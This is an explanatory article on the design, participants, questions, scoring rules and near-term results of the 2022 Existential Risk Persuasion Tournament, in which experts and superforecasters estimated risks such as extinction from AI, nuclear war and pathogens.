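# The design and format of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

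## Why the tournament was built and who took part

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast and how they could do it better, designed the contest and ran it from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts on artificial intelligence (AI), biological, nuclear, climate and general existential risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. All participants estimated how likely various disasters were by dates as late as 2100. They also explained their estimates in writing, argued about them in teams and revised them.

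The organisers wanted a set of numbers that others could cite and dispute. They also expected months of argument to bring specialists and generalists closer together, but this did not happen on the largest disagreements.

### Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability that events will happen by a stated date. Typical questions are who will win a foreign election or whether protests will break out in some country. Participants can change their forecasts as news comes in, and the organisers score everyone after the date has passed. They often use the Brier score, 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who gave the winner of an election an 80% chance scores 0.08, and someone who gave the winner 30% scores 0.98. The rule is "proper",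 meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

Superforecasters were identified by long runs of good scores, which are harder to attribute to luck than a single one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a series of US government-funded tournaments, and identified the volunteers who did best over a year or two of questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasters in the sample were on the correct side of 50% on an average of 75% of days, compared with the 47% expected by chance, and superforecasters were on the correct side almost all the time. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead.

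Three hundred days is much shorter than the time left until 2100, though. AI Impacts cautions that the pattern might not hold for a different kind of question, since information about the weather goes stale in days while information about the climate lasts for decades. Nobody has yet measured how accurate forecasters are about 2100. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, also told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Estimates of extinction risk are often well below 1%.

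Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that their accuracy depends on how close the resemblance is. Past coin tosses are a reliable guide to future ones. For car accidents, the choice of past data might shift an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events have less exact precedents, but even a country's exit from the eurozone, which had never happened by 2015, loosely resembles some past events. Human extinction has no precedent, so a superforecaster's habit of looking for one helps much less.

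### What the organisers thought was wrong with tournaments

Three months before the XPT opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why the existing format suited existential risk so badly. They started with a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored strictly, but their bearing on the distant future is debatable. The questions everyone cares about take decades to resolve, which is too late for the answers to help policymakers.

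Slow feedback delays the prizes and also hinders learning, because people learn to forecast by finding out where they went wrong. A forecaster who must wait 20 years for a score learns nothing in the meantime. Karger and colleagues also thought that such a forecaster would feel less accountable. They cited Tetlock's earlier finding that delayed feedback leads people, especially "hedgehogs" (those who explain most things by one big idea), to make stronger, more theory-driven predictions.

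Forecasts of extreme risks are hard to elicit and score. People tend to ignore very small probabilities until asked about them, and then overestimate them. Ordinary scoring rules do little to correct this. Two forecasters who put a disaster at 1% and 0.1% disagree tenfold, but if it never happens, their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.000002, a difference that would be negligible among a few dozen other questions. Karger and colleagues therefore preferred a logarithmic rule, ln(f), where f is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. If the disaster does happen, the two forecasters score −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who called it impossible scores minus infinity, which no other score can offset. Even this rule helps little with extinction forecasts, because nobody would be alive to score them if extinction occurred.

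High stakes also tempt people to distort their forecasts. Some scholars argue that missing a real threat is so much worse than a false alarm that the scoring rule should punish it more. Karger and colleagues disagreed. They wanted forecasters to report honest probabilities and policymakers to decide afterwards how much caution to apply, because the whole enterprise would lose its credibility if forecasters deliberately skewed their numbers.

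Their other complaint was that tournaments reward accurate answers and nothing else. A contest can consist entirely of pointless questions, and its winners will still look impressive. To grade questions before their answers are known, Karger and colleagues proposed an "evidence ratio", which measures how much one event would change forecasts of a later one:

Evidence ratio = |mean forecast if A happens − mean forecast if A does not happen| ÷ average spread of forecasts within the two cases

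A small constant keeps the denominator above zero. In their invented example, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. Forecasters might then put the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 at 45% if A happens and 10% if it does not. If A is instead the Red Sox winning the World Series, both figures are 15%, so the ratio is zero. An obvious weakness is that the measure reflects what forecasters believe about the link between two events, so a useless question can get a high mark if they are all wrong about the link.

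Explanations also went unscored. A person can be right by accident or wrong despite a sound theory, and policymakers rarely act on a number without an explanation. Karger and colleagues suggested rating an argument by how it changes its readers' accuracy. If p is a reader's forecast before reading, Δ is the change afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the argument's score is the average of (p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)² across its readers. An argument that moves a reader from 30% to 50% gains 0.24 if the event happens and loses 0.16 if it does not.

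Forecasts can be scored against outcomes only when those outcomes become known. For questions about the more distant future, the design relied on reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. The XPT was first called a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", a name for its combination of forecasting and scored argument.

### From grant application to journal article

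Karger and Tetlock had applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that two things had drawn them to the subject. The first was *The Precipice*, a recent book in which the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of his personal estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century: 10% from AI, about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Many people quoted the table, although the estimates were one man's and he was not a specialist in most of the fields. The second was COVID-19, which some people claimed to have predicted. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what a large group had believed about such risks beforehand.

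The existing risk estimates were hard to compare. Luisa Rodriguez once tried to collect published estimates of the chance of nuclear war and recalled finding maybe a handful. In discussions of AI, "risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction. Karger wanted something better, modeled on the regular surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. Those surveys show how expectations change over time and give people who disagree a common starting point.

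The Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, paid for the tournament. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. FRI published its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*, in July 2023 and revised it that August. The report is 754 pages long, and Karger advises most people to read the executive summary. The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, published two anonymous evaluations of the report in summer 2024. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) then published an 18-page, peer-reviewed account of the main findings, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

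### Recruiting the two groups

The organisers invited both superforecasters and specialists partly because they did not know who would be best at forecasting existential risks. In their 2022 paper, they predicted that superforecasters would be more accurate than specialists. They suspected that specialists would be better at spotting early warning signs but quicker to see events that fitted their own theories. They gave even odds that mixed teams would outdo both groups.

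Tetlock's team began recruiting with an open call, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which described a contest on AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war that would pair subject-matter experts with superforecasters. Anyone interested left an email address and could expect a longer survey later. FRI also wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research laboratories in universities and companies, and advertised through blogs and Twitter.

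Hundreds of people replied. Two analysts, working independently, sorted the applicants by publication record and work history. Where they disagreed, a third rater settled the matter after a group discussion. FRI then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise and ended up with 80:

| Field | Experts | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 32 | 40% |
| General (long-run risks to humanity) | 15 | 19% |
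| Biological risk | 12 | 15% |
| Nuclear risk | 12 | 15% |
| Climate | 9 | 11% |

The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks. FRI counted each person as a domain expert only on questions in their own field, so a nuclear specialist forecasting AI risk appears in the results as a non-domain expert.

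FRI could draw its superforecasters from the people identified by Tetlock's earlier tournaments. They had qualified by scoring well on short-run geopolitical questions. FRI also surveyed members of the public separately, using questions similar to the tournament's, for comparison.

The report and FRI's project page list 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, as do Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which introduces a series of forum posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, so the forum series evidently swapped the two numbers.

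### How representative the experts were

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long prioritised existential risk, especially from AI. Attending a meetup is only weak evidence of what someone believes. The recruiting channels partly explain the high share among experts, since many organisations that work on existential risk grew out of the movement or receive funding from it. A representative sample of people who work on existential risk would probably include many effective altruists, but it would not represent AI researchers or nuclear scholars in general. In a comment on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, Vasco Grilo asked for experts from more diverse backgrounds next time.

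The experts had spent more time on existential risk than the superforecasters, though perhaps less than readers would expect. In a survey, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters reported spending more than 200 hours (five weeks of full-time work) directly on existential risk in the previous year. Some of the experts were probably specialists in a related subject, such as machine learning, who had rarely had to think about extinction.

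The reported dropout rates were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Applied to the full rosters, those rates would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. If experts dropped out evenly across fields, only six specialists would remain in nuclear risk and six in biological risk, so each person's opinion could strongly affect the group's median.

Critics of the sample argue that the scientists who joined and stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, because a months-long forecasting tournament is an odd commitment for a working scientist, though a familiar pastime for a superforecaster. If that openness also makes people readier to believe that AI could end humanity, the expert forecasts will be higher than those of the experts who stayed away. The dropout figures alone don't show this, since busy people with demanding jobs would also leave in large numbers, whatever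 their temperament. Everyone submitted forecasts before seeing anyone else's, so FRI could test part of the idea by comparing the early forecasts of those who left with those of the people who stayed. That comparison would still miss the people who never applied. In an appendix to the report, FRI describes how hard experts were to recruit and warns against treating those who signed up as representative of their fields.

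Two results count against the simplest version of the complaint, that FRI had recruited alarmists. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same estimate of the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' estimates of total extinction risk were roughly in line with earlier academic surveys. This second result is weaker evidence, because those surveys may have attracted the same sort of volunteer.

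The two groups differed in several ways at once. In 2022 Karger and colleagues had sketched an ideal comparison in which some teams would be chosen for their forecasting record from among people who knew the subject, and others for their subject knowledge from among people who forecast well. The XPT instead compared people with a track record to people with subject knowledge, and the experts also had closer ties to effective altruism and dropped out at a much higher rate. Any of these differences could have been responsible for the experts' median probability of extinction from AI being several times higher than the superforecasters'.

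## The questions, their dates, and what the resolved ones show

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about disasters by 2100, a date few of them will live to see. FRI therefore also asked questions that would resolve within a few years, hoping the results would show whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. It has now scored 38 of the early forecasts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried they were about disasters by 2100.

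### What FRI asked

In their design paper, Karger and colleagues had argued for combining important questions with ones that would resolve soon enough to score. For the XPT's headline questions, forecasters estimated the probability of catastrophe and of extinction, from particular causes and from all causes together. The shorter-run questions were meant as early indicators. One was about how much would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by 2024, since someone who expects powerful AI soon should also expect spending to climb quickly. Others covered scores on AI tests, the price of green hydrogen, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the minds of people who disagree about a larger question. Some questions weren't tied to a single risk. Bridget Williams, who wrote up that group with FRI, describes forecasts of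 how many people will live under autocracy, how happy Americans will say they are, and whether anyone will found a space colony.

Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, counts 59 questions in the tournament, while FRI's later scoring refers to 172. The larger total includes each forecast separately, so a question about AI and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 adds three to that total but only one to Clancy's.

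FRI required everyone to answer the headline questions. Eighty-eight of the 89 superforecasters and about 30 of the 32 AI experts gave forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction. Far fewer people answered the other questions. According to Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI timeline forecasts, done with FRI, 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts answered the question on when advanced AI would arrive. Only five AI experts answered another question, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), so one of them changing their mind could noticeably move the "expert" median.

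### Catastrophe, extinction and what they leave out

In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, or roughly 800 million people given the 2022 population of about 8 billion. Extinction means a human population below 5,000. For questions about how long humanity will last, FRI also defined "human", excluding digital copies of people. A biological creature qualified if it descended from the humans of 2022 through live births, could mate with them and produce viable offspring, or would look like a member of the genus *Homo* to at least half of an imagined panel of 100 biology professors.

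FRI left the questions about pathogens causing a catastrophe or extinction out of the main tournament and asked them once, in a survey afterwards, because its funders worried that open discussion of deadly pathogens might help someone make one. During the tournament, Clancy reports, participants instead forecast whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humans within five years. For a genetically engineered pathogen by 2100, the medians were 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among domain experts. The often-quoted superforecaster figure of 1.8% for biological catastrophe comes from the later survey. FRI calculated it by adding the medians for engineered and natural pathogens.

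Neither threshold matches Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If AI systems took permanent control of a world with billions of living people, that would fit Ord's definition but would meet neither XPT threshold. FRI probably chose the narrower outcomes because it is easier to write questions with clear answers about them. Deaths can be counted, at least in principle, but a judge would have to decide whether a loss of control was permanent.

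The choice matters most for AI. Hadshar collected arguments for low forecasts from the teams' written rationales. One is that millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a good reason to doubt that the population will fall below 5,000, but it has little bearing on whether humans will stay in charge, so a low forecast of extinction doesn't imply a low forecast of losing control. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers wider outcomes, which FRI asked about in a follow-up project with people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. The two sides were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe. They were closer on whether AI would cause major population declines, very low self-reported well-being or extinction within the next thousand years,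 with medians of 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

### Dates, and one question followed through

The main dates were 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 2024 forecasts were about as long-range as those that had earned superforecasters their reputation. According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the plan was to compare participants' accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. If the same people stayed accurate over longer periods, their forecasts for 2100 would deserve more weight. Prizes for accuracy covered only 2024 and 2030.

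Many questions skipped some of these dates. The headline questions started at 2030. A question on whether the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year had only a 2100 version, so there is no 2030 or 2050 forecast to check sooner. Several of the general questions in Williams's account, including those on autocracy and crop failure, have forecasts for 2050 and 2100 but not 2030. For other questions, forecasters gave a year instead of a probability.

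In the headline question on AI extinction, for example, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by each of three dates. The table gives the median answers to this and some related questions.

| Question and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
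| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The AI experts' median forecast for AI-caused extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The relative gap was widest for the earliest date, but the 2030 result will do almost nothing to settle which group's forecast was better. The question resolves "yes" only if AI causes the population to fall below the threshold, and hardly anyone would then be left to check. If the date passes without such a disaster, the question resolves "no". The median superforecaster gave that outcome 99.9999% and the median AI expert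 gave it 99.98%, so their scores would be almost identical.

The AI timeline questions are more likely to distinguish between forecasters, but their resolution rules bring other problems. One asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median forecasts were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, and those of the five AI experts were 9%, 46% and 87%. Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids arguing over the technical definition of AGI, but makes the result depend on his standards.

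Another question replaced personal judgement with a checklist. It asked when a single AI system would:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- answer questions well across many fields;
- do well on programming problems at the level of a job interview;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of at most 100 hours of play.

Superforecasters gave a median of 2060 and AI experts 2046. A single publicly known system had to meet all four conditions, and someone had to test it. The question could therefore stay unresolved for years after a system was capable enough if nobody had trained it to play the old video game that one condition required.

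### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

Participants gave the probability of an event as a percentage. For quantities and dates they gave several percentiles, such as the years by which they thought there was a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that something would have happened. FRI summarised each group by its median, which a few extreme answers barely affect. In the first round, one superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the lowest recorded answer was zero. Among 88 people, the 21.9% answer alone would raise the mean by about 0.25 percentage points, which is 2,500 times the median.

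A median is still only as reliable as the answers behind it, and small probabilities are hard to report consistently. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes surveys in which Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people each an identically worded question about extinction on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference.

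FRI found something similar in the public survey that accompanied the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median was 5%, close to the experts' 6%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. FRI then showed the same sample ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer again by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The change in format had lowered the median for extinction by a factor of 750,000.

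One explanation is that people who think extinction is possible but very unlikely choose a number that sounds small. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 in daily life, so 5% sounds small to them, as does 1%, but the same 5% written as 1 in 20 sounds enormous next to a chance of 1 in 300,000. But FRI changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so it's unclear from the survey which of them caused the drop. Readers of the results suggested separating the two by giving one group the same rare events as percentages and another group odds with everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

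The lower answers aren't necessarily closer to what people believe, either. The public's odds of extinction from all causes combined were about 650 times lower than the superforecasters' odds of extinction from just asteroids and other causes outside human control. The public's other answers were rough too. Williams reports median guesses that humanity would last until 2500 and that 9 billion more people would be born, which would take about 70 years at the current birth rate.

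One worry was that the format of the questions had affected the tournament's own forecasts just as much. Commenting on FRI's announcement, an FRI employee said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably affected participants less than the public. The employee's reasons were that most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much smaller the effect would be. A reader pointed out that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be large. If a switch to odds lowered superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. FRI had not yet tested the employee's judgement on the tournament's participants.

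### Indicators on which both sides agreed

An early indicator is useful in a debate only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose the people worried about AI give some event a probability of p, and the sceptics give it q. If the event happens, a neutral observer should multiply the odds that the worried side has the better model by p/q. If it doesn't, the multiplier is (1 − p)/(1 − q). When p and q are equal, both multipliers are 1, so the observer learns nothing about which side to trust.

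FRI's 2023 report compared the forecasters most and least concerned about AI on 45 shorter-run XPT indicators and found surprisingly high agreement, although extinction from AI was their largest long-run disagreement. FRI and Morris accepted that at least some of the questions had therefore failed as predictors of existential risk. FRI later tried to generate more informative questions by interviewing AI specialists and superforecasters. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

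Better questions about the pace of AI might still have left much of the disagreement unresolved. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% without that assumption, and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', so much of the dispute was evidently about what AGI would do once it existed, and a test score in 2024 provides little evidence about that.

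An indicator can be useful even when the groups agree on it, because a result that badly surprises them gives both a reason to revise their views. FRI planned to ask participants to update their long-run forecasts once the short-run answers were known.

### The 2025 scores

In September 2025, FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 forecasts that had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI compared the participants with one another, with the public sample and with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

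Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. A difference in short-run forecasting skill is therefore unlikely to explain why experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction.

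Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, but not that it beat extending the trend. Tetlock had found much the same in Expert Political Judgment, his study of specialists' forecasts from the late 20th century. *Long range subjective probability* recounts that experts in that study struggled to outperform people from other fields and to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators.

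The XPT's mix of questions helped the rules. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and assuming more of the same works well for both. It works badly when something changes abruptly, as AI did. Forecasters gave low probabilities to the results that AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

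| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. By the p/q rule, each result favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the evidence because all four results came from the same burst of progress in language models.

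Unlike AI, climate technology progressed more slowly than forecast. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. These differences offset each other in the overall comparison, where the two groups tied.

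FRI divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions and compared the groups' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This gives little support for dismissing either the worried or the unworried as poor forecasters. It is also a weak test of beliefs about AI in particular, because the overall accuracy score combines questions about AI benchmarks with questions about topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Someone who predicted the AI results well could have lost that advantage on the other questions.

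More questions resolve in 2030, including those on global temperature, employment in rich countries and American spending on computer research. Some will again provide little evidence about which group to trust. For example, superforecasters and domain experts both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then. The question of whether Bostrom will affirm AGI by 2030 could provide more evidence, but only if he does. AI experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

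## The four stages and the payments

Participants had up to four chances to answer the XPT's questions. They forecast first alone, then with only fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally after reading other teams' work. FRI offered money for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. On questions that would resolve later, it paid people to predict what other participants would say.

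In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, or 36 to 48 hours in all. This roughly matches Clancy's report that participants typically spent dozens of hours. The organisers also promised a training module, CHAMPS KNOW, which had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial.

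| Stage | Working with | What participants could see | What they submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | The questions and background material | First forecasts and rationales |
| 2 | A team of their own kind | Teammates' forecasts and arguments | Revised forecasts, sometimes on extra questions |
| 3 | A mixed team | Forecasts and arguments from the other kind | Revised forecasts and a shared team rationale |
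| 4 | The same mixed team | Other teams' forecasts and rationales | Final forecasts |

### Forecasting alone

The questions came with long definitions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI spent about six months on them, and that its explanation of an existential catastrophe caused by AI ran to three pages. Some questions also came with data. Forecasters predicting what share of Americans would call themselves happy in 2100 could start from a Gallup poll. Williams notes that the share in that poll fell from 91% in 2008 to 86% in 2019.

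Each participant had to answer the headline questions and also received a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions. Participants could answer more of these, and some answered all of them. At every stage, FRI encouraged participants to write a rationale but did not require one.

Nobody saw anyone else's forecast at this point. Errors that people make separately tend to cancel out when a group's answers are combined, while errors they share do not. Suppose each forecast has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of:

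σ² × [1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n)]

If the forecasts of 80 people are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is about 1% of an individual's. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 31%, and recruiting more people hardly reduces it. Even the first forecasts weren't fully independent, because people had read the same books. A superforecaster who described the tournament in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* started from Ord's *The Precipice* when estimating the risk from causes outside human control.

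The first forecasts were also the baseline for measuring persuasion. This worked for the headline questions but failed for the shorter-run ones, because many people didn't answer those until later. Karger called this a flaw. FRI had too few early answers to the shorter-run questions to tell whether the groups had converged, so it reported only the final forecasts.

### Two kinds of team

In the second stage, superforecasters were teamed with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. The expert teams included people from all the fields, so a nuclear specialist and an AI researcher could question each other. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.

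Starting with teams made up of only one kind of forecaster let FRI see what each kind concluded after pooling their knowledge, before the other kind could influence them. If FRI had mixed the teams immediately, it could not have separated the effect of discussion in general from the effect of meeting people with a different background.

That separation is incomplete, though. According to Clancy, every superforecaster team merged with an expert team in the third stage, leaving no unmixed teams for comparison. Any change in forecasts after the merger may have come from the new teammates or from the extra weeks of thinking.

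A mixed team could also have few specialists on any one subject. According to the superforecaster's account, 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts answered the question on extinction from AI. AI experts were therefore about 17% of the total, or fewer than two in an average group of ten. On an optional question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment, two of the 40 people were AI experts.

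The team stages lasted nearly three months and took place on an online platform. In the fourth stage, participants read other teams' work and could update their forecasts one last time. This let teams find arguments they had missed, although one superforecaster recalled that other teams rarely had anything important to add.

### Team rationales

Towards the end, each team combined its members' explanations in a wiki, a shared page that they could all edit. Williams describes what FRI asked the teams to include:

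- the strongest argument for the team's median forecast;
- arguments for any lower and higher forecasts that the team considered plausible;
- the main disagreements and sources of uncertainty.

For example, one question was whether anyone would establish a self-sustaining space colony by 2100. The median forecast was 3% among superforecasters and 12.5% among experts. Forecasters with low estimates argued that nobody had a political or economic reason to build one, and pointed out how hard it had been to settle places like Antarctica. Those with high estimates thought that a few billionaires' wishes might be enough and that technology could advance quickly. The two percentages alone would not reveal that the forecasters disagreed about motives as well as engineering.

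The format required teams to record minority views, but not how many members held each view or how much an argument had affected anyone's forecast. Williams warns against reading the arguments as a consensus or a complete list.

FRI and Morris say the tournament's written record runs to more than five million words. Research assistants and analysts summarised it for the report, and Karger cautions that readers see the debate through the summarisers' understanding of it. Most arguments were therefore selected twice, first by a team deciding what to put in its wiki and then by FRI's staff deciding what to report.

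### What FRI paid for

The recruitment notice offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Someone who worked the minimum hours would earn $42 to $56 an hour at the bottom of that range and $208 to $278 at the top. Ten people who completed the entry survey would also win $2,000 each, with better odds for those who answered certain forecasting questions accurately.

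FRI held part of its grant in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the shorter-run questions, using a proper scoring rule to calculate them. Someone forecasting in 2022 would have to wait eight years for the second payment. One superforecaster thought of another reward, a verified record of long-range accuracy. Anyone who scored in the top tenth in 2050 might be one of only a dozen or so people in the world known to have forecast well 28 years ahead.

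FRI also wanted to reward good arguments, and according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the process was meant to encourage rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 2022 proposal to score an argument by how much it reduced its readers' errors was based on the same idea. Such a score is hard to calculate in a months-long team discussion. Someone who has read dozens of comments may not know which one changed their mind, and nobody can yet tell whether the change improved a forecast about 2100. The superforecaster remembered "some sort of rewards" for influential comments but gave them little attention, so the bonuses can't have had much effect on that person.

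On the long-run existential risk questions, FRI asked participants for three numbers: their own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what experts in the field would say. It paid for accuracy on the two predictions but paid nothing for the participant's own belief, because the promise of $10 in 2100 would not make anyone try harder in 2022.

### How reciprocal scoring works

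Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing skilled forecasters into two independent teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median. The prize would be inversely proportional to the squared distance between the two:

Prize ∝ 1 ÷ (f − m)²

Here f is the forecaster's answer and m is the other team's median. As written, the formula gives an infinite prize for a perfect match, so a real contest would need a cap. Alternatively, the contest could subtract (f − m)² from a fixed sum. The organisers can calculate either prize as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about the next century.

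In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening by 2100 but expects the superforecasters' median to be 1%. This person would enter 5% as their own belief and 1% as their prediction of the superforecasters' median. FRI would score only the 1%. If the median turned out to be 1%, the squared distance would be zero. Someone who entered 5% for both would miss by four percentage points, for a squared distance of 16.

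It matters that the belief and the prediction are separate answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues also modelled a forecaster who gives just one answer and cares about both the truth and the prize:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

U is the forecaster's satisfaction, θ is the true answer and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts. The weights α and π measure how much the forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize, and C(e) is the cost of putting in effort e. The best single answer is a weighted average:

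f = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average forecast) ÷ (α + π)

If forecasters have no reason to think the others are biased, their estimate of the truth is also their best guess of the average, so they report what they believe. But suppose the forecaster in the example must give a single answer and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The best answer is then (5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 4 = 2%, which is between their belief of 5% and their prediction of 1% for the average.

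FRI's stated design avoided this problem by asking for the numbers separately. But in the superforecaster's account, long-run forecasts were scored by how closely they matched the median forecast of participants the forecaster had not interacted with. Anyone who understood the rules that way had a reason to shift their stated belief towards the answer they expected from others.

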